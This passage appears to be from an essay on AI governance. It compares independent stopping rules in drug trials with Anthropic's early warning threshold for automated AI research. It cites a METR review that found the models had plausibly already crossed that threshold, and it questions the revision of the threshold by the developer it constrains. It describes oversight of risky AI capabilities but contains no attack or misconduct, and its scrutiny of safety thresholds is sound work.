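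Medicine has a partial solution for making decisions on incomplete evidence. In many large drug trials, an independent committee examines the results while the trial is still running and can recommend stopping it under rules written before the results came in. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research is similar. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A warning threshold is not much use if two groups with access to the same models cannot tell whether the models have crossed it. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report. The new definition may be an improvement, but a stopping rule loses much of its value if the people it is meant to stop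 can change it during the work.
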